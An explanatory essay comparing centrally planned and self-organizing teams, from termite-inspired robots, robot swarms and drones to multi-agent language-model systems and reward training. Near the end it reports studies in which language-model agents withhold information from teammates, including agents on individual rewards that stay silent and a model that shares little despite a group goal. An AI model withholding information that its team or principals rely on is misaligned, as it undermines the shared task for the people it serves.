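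Ants build bridges with their bodies without being given a picture of a bridge. Rubenstein said in National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots* that robots should eventually respond to a body of water in the same way, but that nobody really understands how to make them do this.

### A blueprint turned into traffic rules

TERMES, a system of construction robots inspired by termites, also starts from a finished design, but a compiler first turns the design into local rules. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes robots 17.5 cm long that carry foam bricks and can climb a step one brick high.

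The compiler flattens the design into a map that gives the final height of each stack of bricks. It then draws an arrow between each pair of neighbouring stacks to show which way robots may travel. Robots must be able to reach every stack from the entrance and leave again without climbing more than one brick at a time. The arrows must not form a loop, and each row has to grow outwards from one brick, because the robots can't force a brick into a gap between two others. The compiler fills in arrows row by row and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. In the worst case this takes exponential time, although Werfel and colleagues expect it to be much faster for typical buildings. Some designs have no valid map, which the compiler reports before any robot starts.

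Every robot gets the same map and carries bricks along the arrows. It adds a brick to the stack that it has just left if three conditions hold:

- The stack is lower than its final height.
- Every stack with an arrow leading to this one is either higher or finished.
- Every stack that this one's arrows lead to is level with it, unless the map never lets robots cross between them because the final step will be too high.

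Suppose a row of three stacks, X, Y and Z, should be 1, 2 and 1 bricks high, with arrows from X to Y to Z. Only X is in place. The first robot can put a brick on Y. The second robot also finds Y too low, but Z is now one brick lower than Y, so the third condition fails. It walks on and puts its brick on Z. The third robot finds Y and Z level and adds the last brick to Y. If the second robot had added its brick to Y immediately, it would have left a two-brick drop from Y to Z that no robot could climb down.

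Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following this rule will complete any design that the compiler accepts, whatever order they arrive in. The main risk is a deadlock, but the unfinished stacks can't all be waiting for a neighbour. A chain from each waiting stack to the one it is waiting for can't turn back on itself, and the arrows have no loops, so the chain must end at a stack that is not waiting, where a robot can add a brick.

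The robots don't need information about what has been built elsewhere. If someone adds or removes bricks in a way that fits the rules, they carry on. A central planner with a list of brick placements would have to detect the change and revise the list. However, a component with the whole design has to do the difficult part first, and it can do so only for designs with the right structure.

The proof covers the rule and assumes that the robots work. To test the robots, Werfel and colleagues had one build a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours. It made only one mistake in 342 attempts to line itself up on a brick and four in 240 turns. But it attempted so many such actions that the experimenters had to put it back on the ground and reset it six times, or once for every five bricks. The causes included dust on a sensor, an unreported low battery and a fall from the staircase. At that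 rate, a building of 1,000 bricks would need about 200 resets, and probably more because the robots would have to walk further with each brick.

### When partly broken robots hold back a swarm

The usual argument for robot swarms is that they have many interchangeable members and no central component whose failure would stop them all. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examines this claim for a swarm whose robots must stay in wireless contact while they move towards a beacon and surround it. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it turns back if too few of its other neighbours are still in contact with the lost one.

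Winfield and Nembrini considered how six kinds of fault would affect five things the swarm has to do. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, 9 had minor effects and 6 were serious. Total failure was the least harmful fault, because the other robots treat a dead robot as an obstacle and go round it. All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer travel but might still be communicating. The other robots try to stay near it, so it acts as an anchor. Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that robot swarms deserve to be called robust.

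In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield measured the anchoring effect with ten small e-puck robots. Each robot can sense whether light from the beacon reaches it, but not where the light comes from. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference makes the group drift towards the beacon. A robot that hasn't had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turns towards its neighbours, which holds the group together. The group needs at least five robots to find the beacon.

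The researchers disabled robots in a swarm and timed how long the swarm took to get away from them, with ten runs for each condition. A swarm not slowed by failures would have needed 328 seconds. With one completely dead robot it took 387 seconds, and with two it took 453. With one robot whose motors had failed but whose infrared signals still worked, it took 879 seconds. With two such robots, it took an average of 1,279 seconds. The swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and in those six runs it left up to three healthy robots behind.

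To estimate what would happen in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield combined these times with a reliability model. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go before its last robot is clear, so the time to escape grows in proportion to the number of robots, N. From the single-anchor result, they set it at 87.9 × N seconds. They assumed that a swarm can cope if no more than a tenth of its robots fail during that time, and that a robot runs for an average of eight hours before it breaks down. The chance that a robot fails within t hours is then

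p = 1 − e<sup>−t/8</sup>

With 40 robots, the escape takes 3,516 seconds, or almost an hour, and p is 11.5%. On average 4.6 robots fail in that time, but the swarm can cope with only four. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Robots | Time to escape | Average failures in that time | Failures the swarm can cope with | Chance of coping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
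| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 17.3 | 8 | 0.5% |

Adding robots makes this swarm less reliable because it causes more failures and lengthens the time in which others can happen. More reliable robots would help a lot. If they ran for an average of 24 hours before failing, a swarm of 70 would still have a 90% chance of coping with failures.

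Only the figures for ten robots rest on experiments. The model also assumes that every fault is of the worst kind, and the eight-hour average comes from other researchers' records of 13 different robots. The exact size at which this swarm would fail is therefore uncertain, but the anchoring effect is clear. This one case is enough to refute the claim that swarms are robust by default. Anchoring should be less of a problem in swarms whose members work in parallel and don't need to stay together.

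A Kilobot can't directly sense that its motors have stalled or that another robot has pushed it, but it can detect the problem when its measured distances to neighbours don't match its supposed movement. It can then restart its motors, tell others to go round it or work out its position again. Without these checks, rare faults could halt the shape-building. A swarm might also deal with faults before they occur. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested a kind of predictive maintenance for robots that wear out gradually. This approach performed as well as or better than waiting for faults in almost all cases.

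### Drones that predict and drones that react

Boids-style rules are popular for drones because they take little computing. In a forest, the drones also need a rule that pushes them away from trees, which slows them down. Weakening this push makes them faster but increases the risk of a crash.

In *Predictive Control of Aerial Swarms in Cluttered Environments*, Soria, Schiano and Floreano compared such reactive rules with predictive control. The predictive controller uses a model of how drones move to forecast where each drone and its nearest neighbours will be. It then searches for accelerations that will keep the drones at the right distance, speed and heading without wasting effort, while maintaining minimum safe distances. It repeats this calculation as the drones fly.

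In one simulated flight through obstacles, five predictive drones finished 57% faster than five reactive ones. The difference was smaller when averaged over ten flights. With few obstacles, the predictive drones took 20.5 seconds and the reactive ones 21.6, and at the highest obstacle density they took 20.7 and 27.5 seconds respectively. The predictive drones also stayed in better order and hit nothing, while the reactive drones occasionally touched obstacles at the higher densities. But in the single flight, the predictive drones came within 3 cm of an obstacle, compared with 14 cm for the reactive ones, because their calculation included no penalty for flying close.

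The researchers used an evolutionary search to tune the reactive rules, so the comparison was about as fair to those rules as such comparisons usually are. However, the search favoured orderly flight and few collisions, so some of the gap in speed may come from that choice of goals.

In the tests, one computer on the ground calculated and radioed the commands for all the predictive drones, although its calculation for each drone considered only a few neighbours. This is easy to misread in EPFL's *Helping drone swarms avoid obstacles without hitting each other* (2021), a press release from the researchers' university, where Soria says that the drones are "commanded using local information". According to Bitcraze's *Real time control of a swarm of Crazyflies in artificial forests* (2021), a post on the drone maker's website, the central design limited the group to five drones.

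The comparison therefore changed two things at once, because the predictive drones used both prediction and a central computer. *Distributed Predictive Drone Swarms in Cluttered Environments* (Soria, Schiano and Floreano, 2021) describes the researchers' next controller, which kept the prediction but let each drone make its own decisions. Bitcraze's post describes the drones' flights through clutter with this controller as safe and cohesive, which suggests that much of the benefit came from prediction and did not require a central planner.

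### Leaders that any robot can replace

When the TERMES results came out, Nagpal said in *Self-organizing robots* (2014) that the best system might be somewhere between centralised and decentralised. Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues built an intermediate system in *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (2024). Their robots form temporary hierarchies, each with a "brain" at the top that acts as a central planner.

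At first, every robot is the brain of a group of one. When two robots from different groups meet, each tries to recruit the other, and they compare their groups' scores, which are random unless the designer defines them differently. The robot from the lower-scoring group becomes the other's "child" and brings along any robots below it. Children pass what they sense up the hierarchy, and parents pass instructions down. The brain chooses the group's formation, and each parent assigns its children to places in it or hands them to another robot. A robot can still prioritize its own observations, for example to avoid an obstacle.

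Each robot communicates only with others nearby, so adding robots doesn't make it harder to connect to the group. If the robot acting as the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over and keeps the same goals and formation. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the system with real drones and ground robots on tasks such as search and rescue, and with up to 250 robots in simulation.

This hierarchy removes the main weakness of a central planner, which is that its failure stops the group. A designer can still program the group almost as if it were one robot, without having to find local rules by trial and error. However, the missions were proofs of concept. They showed that such a hierarchy can work but did not measure how often it would outperform a fixed planner or a flat swarm. Partial failure could also be a problem. A brain that stops working is easy to notice, but one that keeps sending instructions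 based on a faulty sensor may be much harder to detect and would affect every robot below it.

### A language model in each robot

Like an ant, a foraging robot that has brought an item home can go back to where it found the item, follow another's trail or search somewhere new. The central-place foraging algorithm, a standard program for this, chooses among these options at random, with probabilities that depend on seven settings. Designers tune the settings with a genetic algorithm, which tests many combinations and recombines the best.

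*LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) replaces these random choices with decisions by a language model, GPT-5-mini. Each simulated robot queries its own copy after delivering an item, after returning home with nothing, and after searching for 60 seconds without success. Ordinary code still handles driving and collision avoidance.

The researchers tested 36 combinations of team size, arena size and arrangement of items, with ten 20-minute trials each. The language model version collected more in 33 of them, and its average improvement was 70%. The gain was 142% when the items lay in four equal clusters, 49% when the clusters varied in size, and 19% when the items were scattered at random. It collected less in the other three combinations, by at most 7%, and all three had random items in the largest arena. This makes sense, since choosing destinations carefully helps little when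 every place is equally promising.

The result is weaker evidence about local rules in general, because the researchers tuned the standard program on only one of the 36 combinations, with six robots and 128 items in an 8-metre arena, and used the same settings for the other 35. Tuning took 600 hours of simulated time, so repeating it for every combination would have taken 21,600 hours. The comparison is realistic for a designer who must also choose settings without knowing the conditions in advance. In a warehouse that stays the same for years, the tuned program might do as well or better.

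After an unsuccessful trip, the language model could also send a robot back to a place where that robot had found something earlier, which the standard program doesn't allow. Some of the gain may come from this extra option, so it would have been useful to test a version of the standard program that included it as a third condition.

In Rahman and colleagues' Boids experiment, using a language model to compute a fixed rule only made the birds slower and worse. In Li and colleagues' robot experiment, judgement helps because the best choice depends on circumstances that the designer didn't anticipate. The coordination is still mostly emergent, since no robot assigns tasks to others and the language models don't exchange messages. But the trails are entries in a shared database that every robot can read at the base, so the robots have more than local information. Li and colleagues did not include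 a central planner, which could have used the same database to send each robot to a different cluster.

### Ants as an algorithm

The classic test of ant colony optimisation is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In the original version, which Marco Dorigo, Vittorio Maniezzo and Alberto Colorni published in 1996 as *Ant System*, each artificial ant builds a complete tour. From city i, it picks an unvisited city j with probability

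P(i → j) = τ<sub>ij</sub><sup>α</sup> (1/d<sub>ij</sub>)<sup>β</sup> / Σ<sub>l</sub> τ<sub>il</sub><sup>α</sup> (1/d<sub>il</sub>)<sup>β</sup>

Here τ is the amount of scent on a link, d is its length, and the sum runs over all the cities the ant has yet to visit. The exponents α and β set how much scent and distance matter. When all the ants have finished, the program updates every link:

τ<sub>ij</sub> ← (1 − ρ) τ<sub>ij</sub> + Σ<sub>k</sub> Q / L<sub>k</sub>

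A fraction ρ of the pheromone on each link evaporates, and each ant k that used the link adds Q/L<sub>k</sub>, where Q is a constant and L<sub>k</sub> is the length of the ant's whole tour. Ants with longer tours therefore add less.

Suppose an ant at city A can still go to B, which is 20 km away, or to C or D, both 40 km away. Every link has a scent of 1, α is 1 and β is 2. The ant chooses B with probability 67% and C and D with 17% each. In this round, one ant completes a tour of 120 km that includes the link from A to C, and another completes a tour of 160 km that includes the link from A to D. Neither goes from A to B. If ρ is 0.5 and Q is 120, the new amounts of scent are:

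- A to B: 0.5
- A to C: 0.5 + 120/120 = 1.5
- A to D: 0.5 + 120/160 = 1.25

An ant in the same position in the next round chooses B with probability 42%, C with 32% and D with 26%. It is now more likely to choose C than D, although they are equally far away, because C was part of a shorter tour.

Unlike real ants, which do not need to know the length of a branch, the algorithm measures each complete tour and rewards its links based on the tour's length. It therefore evaluates local choices by a global result, much like the shared reward in trained teams.

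Dorigo and Luca Maria Gambardella tested an improved version, *Ant Colony System*, in 1997. Its best tour was 1.7% longer than the shortest possible one for a problem with 532 cities, and 2.4% longer for one with 783. Manfred Padberg and Giovanni Rinaldi had already found a tour for the 532-city problem in 1987 and proved that no shorter one exists. Dorigo and Gambardella then added a second program that tried to shorten each tour by removing three links and reconnecting the pieces. With this addition, tours were on average 0.1% longer than the shortest possible for 532 cities and 0.4% longer for 783, though a genetic algorithm that also used local improvement came even closer to the shortest tours.

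Methods designed for this problem have since handled much larger instances. In 2006, a team using the exact solver Concorde found a tour of 85,900 points and proved it optimal, which took about 136 years of processor time. Keld Helsgaun's program LKH, which repeatedly swaps links in a single tour, found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. LKH does not prove optimality by itself, so the 0.05% figure relies on a separately calculated lower bound on tour length.

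Ant colony optimization finds fairly good tours for the travelling salesman problem using simple rules, but it performs worse than methods that exploit the problem's structure. The solver Concorde can rule out huge numbers of tours at once, whereas the ants' scent trails record only which links have worked well so far. The gap would be smaller on a messier problem for which nobody has spent decades developing specialized methods.

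### Central search and learned routes

Multi-robot route finding allows a closer comparison, because researchers can run central planners and local rules on the same maps. POGEMA, a benchmark that Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues published in 2025, does this on grids that include mazes, random obstacles and a warehouse. It measures how many robots reach their goals and how long they take, as well as computing time and performance on unfamiliar maps.

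LaCAM, which Keisuke Okumura introduced in 2023, is a central planner for robots with one goal each. It keeps track of where all the robots are and searches for a sequence of joint moves. Instead of listing the millions of possible joint moves at each step, it generates one at a time and goes back for others if it gets stuck. An improved version solved 99% of a standard set of problems with up to 1,000 robots within ten seconds on a desktop computer.

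The competing local methods are policies that robots learned in training. Each robot sees only a small area around itself, though it usually also knows the way to its goal on the fixed map. LaCAM did best on POGEMA's one-goal problems. General-purpose learning methods, which train a team on a shared reward, did far worse than policies designed for route finding.

MAPF-GPT, which Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues published in 2025, outperformed earlier learned policies designed for route finding and narrowed the gap with central search. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, trained on a billion examples of individual robots' moves in solutions found by LaCAM. When it runs, each robot acts on what it can see, without a central planner. But the policy still relies on central planning done beforehand, as TERMES does with its compiler, because it learned to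 approximate LaCAM's decisions.

With a local policy, the work per robot stays the same as the team grows. If each robot considers an area of 11 by 11 cells, 1,000 robots need 100 times as much computing as 10 robots, and each can do its own share. A central search must account for interactions among all the robots. A later version of MAPF-GPT, also from 2025, ran with a million simulated robots on one map. This shows that the method scales, but not how close the routes were to the best ones.

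Learned policies can also give better results with very large teams. *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 10,000 simulated robots that each received a new goal on reaching the last one. Robots using the learned policy completed on average 16% more tasks than those using the best search-based planners in the comparison. They had also learned by imitating a central planner, and they followed guidance computed from the whole map to keep traffic flowing.

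The better approach depends on the number of robots. For tens or hundreds, central search finds good routes so quickly that there is little reason to give up planning for all the robots together. For many thousands with a constant stream of new goals, central search has too little time to plan well between moves, and a local policy that approximates good plans can achieve more. The most successful local policies still depend on central planning for their training, their guidance or both.

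### What arenas and simulators leave out

Robots in the POGEMA benchmark always complete a move in exactly one step, which probably favours central planning over local rules. Suppose a plan sends robot A through a cell one step before robot C. If A's wheels slip for a step, C arrives while A is still there and they crash, even though the plan was correct on the grid. Central planners for real robots need another program that makes C wait until A has passed, and one slow robot can then delay many others. Local rules that check whether the next cell is free handle the slip more easily.

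Local rules can also look better in simulation than they are. In *Autonomous robots* (2014), Nagpal says that a simulation "can only go so far" because physical interactions and differences between robots matter. The Kilobots produced two effects that idealised models of swarms do not predict. Traffic jams formed behind unusually slow robots, and robots travelling along the edge of the starting group sometimes knocked stationary ones out of place. This left sharp corners that caused more collisions and made the edge still more uneven, a positive feedback that no one had programmed.

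Small experiments also miss rare faults. If each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in any hour, a breakdown will occur in about one of every 100 one-hour tests with ten robots. In a 12-hour run with 1,024 robots, there will be about 12 breakdowns. Werfel and colleagues used only three robots, and a person replaced their batteries and put out each new brick. Their simulated building site had 20 robots and didn't require this help.

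Simulations can also obscure the effects of computing time. In LLM-Foraging, each robot made about 21 calls to the language model per trial, averaging 6.6 seconds each, for a total of about 140 out of 1,200 seconds. Li and colleagues note that such delays would matter more on real hardware or if robots had to decide more often. A foraging robot can wait at its base for a few seconds, but a drone approaching a tree at half a metre per second would travel more than three metres before the answer arrived.

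## Experiments on how to organise teams of language-model agents

Unlike ants and Kilobots, which can do very little alone, a language-model agent can often finish a whole job by itself, and its instructions usually describe that job in full. In most of these experiments, every agent is therefore given the system-level task, which rules out emergent coordination in the strict sense. The experiments mainly test whether capable agents can divide up work among themselves or need an orchestrator to do it. They also test whether a group is worth using at all, since one good agent with the whole group's budget is a strong alternative.

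### Five ways to organise the same agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, ran the most comprehensive comparison so far, which they first described in a preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They kept the prompts and tools the same and changed only the model and the organisation:

- **Single agent.** One agent works through the task in up to ten rounds.
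- **Independent.** Three agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- **Central.** An orchestrator divides the task among three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
- **Peer-to-peer.** Three agents work on the task and debate their findings for three rounds, without an orchestrator.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

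The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. Stronger models have since replaced all nine. There were 260 configurations across six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks did not include Sonnet 3.7 because Anthropic had withdrawn it.

The table compares the average success rates of three kinds of team with that of a single agent on five of the benchmarks. The changes are relative, so a rise from 20% to 30% would count as +50%.

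| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent | Central | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
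| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The largest gain and the largest loss are also large in absolute terms. Central teams raised the success rate on financial questions from 34.9% to 63.1%, and independent agents lowered it on Minecraft crafting from 56.8% to 17.0%. The 9.2% gain for peer-to-peer teams on web browsing is only about three percentage points. On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, independent agents did 1.7% better than a single agent and central teams did 19.2% worse.

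The agents' logs contain a possible explanation for the different results in finance and crafting. A single agent answering a question about a merger searched the news, then company filings, then further sources, and explored none of them in depth. A central team could give regulatory news to one agent, filings to another and the effects on the business to a third. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, and the team used the rest of its budget on messages.

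Having an orchestrator made little difference to the average success rate across all six benchmarks. Peer-to-peer teams succeeded 47.7% of the time, single agents 46.6%, central teams 46.3% and hybrid teams 45.2%. Only independent agents did clearly worse, at 37.0%. In a smaller test on web browsing, the orchestrator's ability seemed to matter less than the workers'. For all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers, but only by two to five percentage points.

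The budgets were probably less equal than they seem. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of rounds and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) per trial for every organisation. But they also report about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents as for central or peer-to-peer teams, although all three succeeded about equally often. By at least one way of counting, the teams therefore used far more tokens. The extra tokens should have helped the teams, so they don't explain why the teams did no better on average.

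### What the error figures measure

The best-known result from this work is an estimate of how much each type of team amplifies errors. Relative to a single agent at 1, Kim and colleagues give a factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peer-to-peer teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for central ones. A single agent already fails 53% of the time, so the first factor cannot mean that independent agents give wrong answers 17 times as often. Even twice as often would put their failure rate above 100%.

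Dividing the average failure rates gives much smaller factors, 63.0/53.4 or 1.18 for independent agents and 53.7/53.4 or 1.01 for central teams. Kim and colleagues put this task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The larger figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The researchers used one figure for each organisation across all six benchmarks. In their statistical model, this figure has no detectable effect on success by itself, but it does in combination with the single agent's success rate.

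The independent teams were also at an unusual disadvantage because the program that joined their outputs did not try to pick the best one. Suppose three agents each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another. On a question with two possible answers, a majority vote would be right 65% of the time. With a checker that could recognise a correct answer, as in best-of-N, the group would succeed 94% of the time. Joining the outputs without comparing them gives neither benefit, so the factor of 17.2 is weak evidence about independent agents whose work somebody checks.

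In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents overlooked information they had already established, compared with 8.3% for central teams and 11.2% for peer-to-peer teams. Checking therefore seems to help whether an orchestrator or a peer does it. Hybrid teams, which combine an orchestrator with peer-to-peer communication, had coordination failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for central teams and 3.2% for peer-to-peer teams.

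### When more agents stop helping

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would predict when a team is worthwhile. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when b is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below this, more agents should help, and above it they should do harm.

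The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero. The second number is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark. In the published version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

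Their own averages also show that the rule leaves out a lot. Single agents had almost the same success rate on three benchmarks, between 31.8% and 34.9%, but using a central team changed that rate by +0.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, −19.2% on Terminal-Bench and +80.8% on Finance-Agent. Evidently, whether the work could be divided mattered more than how often a single agent failed.

The full 20-parameter model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations it has not seen. A version that uses only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead and errors add very little. The full model is better at ranking, and picks the best organisation for 87% of unseen configurations from the same benchmarks. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three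 newer language models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0, it wrongly predicted for all three that hybrid teams would do best at web browsing. A central or peer-to-peer team did best in each case.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on a different kind of work. They first point out that chance alone can produce the pattern the rule predicts. Suppose a single agent and a team both solve 45% of tasks in the long run, with either of two models. In a test of 20 tasks, the single agent might by luck solve 7 with one model and 11 with the other, while the team solves 9 both times. The team then appears to gain ten percentage points where the single agent is weak and to lose ten where it is strong.

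Kim and colleagues tested their rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with 20 tasks each, and it correctly predicted the result for 15 of them. Yang and Shi simulated this kind of test. Results this good occurred in 4% of runs when the benefit of a team shrank as single agents improved, and in 1% when it did not. The 15 correct predictions are therefore some evidence for the rule, but weaker evidence than they seem.

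In their own test, Yang and Shi used simulated customers who contacted an airline, a shop or a telephone company. In the single-agent setup, one agent could both talk to the customer and use the company's database. In the team setup, three agents split this work: an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi wrote their analysis plan in advance, then ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. They set each team's token limit at four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation used.

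The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, and about equally well in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. The rule predicted a gain in the two cases where the single agent was clearly below 45%, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Many conversations ended because the team ran out of tokens, but removing the limit at best brought the team level with the single agent, at 5.5 times the typical token use.

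The team also had a serious design fault, because its orchestrator could not see the definitions of the database tools. The database agent followed only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change a record exactly as written, and some of the others named tools that did not exist. When Yang and Shi gave the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, the agent carried out 13 of 18 orders unchanged, but they did not repeat the main experiment. The results are strong evidence against this team and weaker evidence against central teams in customer service. They also depend on which model simulates the customer. With a different model, the one tied case became a ten-point gain for the team.

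Neither study included large teams. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the total number of reasoning turns that n agents take:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

It gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each turn must get shorter as the team grows. Tests with two of the models used up to nine agents, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. But total token use kept rising with team size, and neither figure shows whether the applications got better.

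### Teams that learn to organise themselves

In these experiments, people had designed the organisations, and nobody had trained the models to work in them. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents learn how to cooperate. A team consists of four copies of one small language model, with no leader, roles or order of turns. Each agent works on its own copy of the problem and sees nothing of what the others do except the messages they send it. It can message one teammate or all of them, and it decides when to read the messages it receives.

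The whole team receives one reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25c)

S is 1 if at least one agent finds the right answer and 0 otherwise, and c is the fraction of its token allowance that the team used. A team that succeeds with half its allowance gets a reward of 0.875, and a team that fails gets 0. Eight teams attempt each problem separately. Training makes everything a team's members wrote, including their messages, more likely if the team's reward is above the average of the eight and less likely if it is below. Unlike Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards, this method does not estimate what each agent contributed.

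Jha and colleagues describe the setting as a Dec-POMDP, a formal model in which agents have separate observations and a shared reward. They chose two tasks that place opposite demands on a team as it grows. In the first, each agent receives a private number, and the team has to list all the numbers in order. No agent can do this without hearing from all the others. In the second, the agents look for the exit from a branching maze of 391 rooms. Any of them could find it alone, but a complete search takes up to 780 moves, which is usually more than one agent is allowed.

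Two formulas describe the difference. In the number task, suppose each transfer of a number from one agent to another succeeds with probability q. In a team of N agents, a given agent needs N − 1 transfers, so it gets the full list with probability q<sup>N−1</sup>. Any of the N agents may be the one that succeeds, which gives an upper limit for the team:

P<sub>coord</sub> ≤ min(1, Nq<sup>N−1</sup>)

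In the maze, if each agent finds the exit independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is

P<sub>search</sub> = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

With q at 0.7 and p at 0.1, the results are:

| Agents | Upper limit for combining numbers | Chance of finding the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

For four agents, the first formula gives 4 × 0.343, or 1.37. This is above 1, so the limit is 1 and excludes no result. The formula's value falls quickly for larger teams, while independent search keeps improving. Communication also has to become more reliable as a team grows. For a given agent to have the full list 90% of the time, each transfer must succeed 96.5% of the time with four agents and 99.3% with sixteen.

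### Sharing numbers

In the number task, trained teams of four succeeded 93% of the time, up from less than 2% before training. Jha and colleagues compared them with teams that learned by imitating their own successful attempts, which reached 35%. A second comparison group, whose agents could send messages but were rewarded only for their own correct answers, reached 13%.

The researchers then enlarged the teams without further training. With eight agents, the s3 teams solved more than 25 times as many problems as the better of the two comparison groups. The lead was about 53 percentage points, so the success rates must have been about 55% and 2%. The ratio is so large mainly because the comparison group by then solved almost no problems. With twelve agents, the lead shrank to about 18 points, and with sixteen, all the methods did badly, which is consistent with the first formula.

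Early in training, about half of the s3 teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% had settled on a procedure in which each agent sent its number to everyone once, usually before reading any messages. Nobody required this procedure, but the agents' instructions included an example of such a message. The example's phrase "Please share your own assignment" still appeared in 23% of messages late in training. Training seems to have selected and refined a suggestion already in the instructions.

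Agents with individual rewards learned to do the opposite. More and more of them waited for the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent one. As in Pigou's problem of the two roads, agents gained individually from a choice that hurt the group. Late in training, silent agents were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for those that sent messages, but a silent member lowered its team's chance of success by about six percentage points.

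The agents do not seem to have worked this out. Their written reasoning mentioned rewards in only about 1% of turns, and silent agents often wrote that they were going to send their number. A teammate's message tended to interrupt them before they did, and then they were busy with their inbox. Individual rewards created no incentive during training to correct this.

Models can also withhold information without any such training. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight widely used models that were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. The researchers replaced one side of the communication with a program to see whether models failed because they could not coordinate or because they did not share. An explicit procedure roughly doubled the results of models that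 could not coordinate, and a small reward for sharing helped those that did not share. A capable agent that knows the group's goal may therefore still need rules about what to send and when.

### Searching a maze

The maze gives a stricter test because Jha and colleagues could compare each team with best-of-N. They trained agents to search alone, using the same problems and the same amount of practice, and counted a success if any of N such agents found the exit. The s3 teams' lead depended on the number of agents:

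| Agents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over best-of-N, in percentage points | −8.3 | +4.7 | +9.4 | +7.3 | +0.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

Communicating agents had their largest lead over independent ones in teams of four, at 89.6% against 80.2%. That lead is not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the smaller lead in teams of six is. With eight or more agents, independent searchers also nearly always found the exit, so communication could add little. The practical benefit of communication in this maze is that four communicating agents do almost as well as six independent ones.

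Messages helped because all the agents see the doors of a room in the same order. In teams trained without messages, agents tended to start with the same door, and their success rate fell to 70% when the exit was behind the third one. Communicating agents announced which branch they were taking and reported those they had finished. Agents trained to search alone had a simpler solution, which was to choose at random, and almost evenly, among the three doors at the first junction. This randomness helped coordinate them, as errors in direction did for the ants.

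The shared reward made no detectable difference in this task. Agents with individual rewards reached 90.6%, because a report about an empty branch saved everyone time and each agent could use the others' reports to find the exit for itself.

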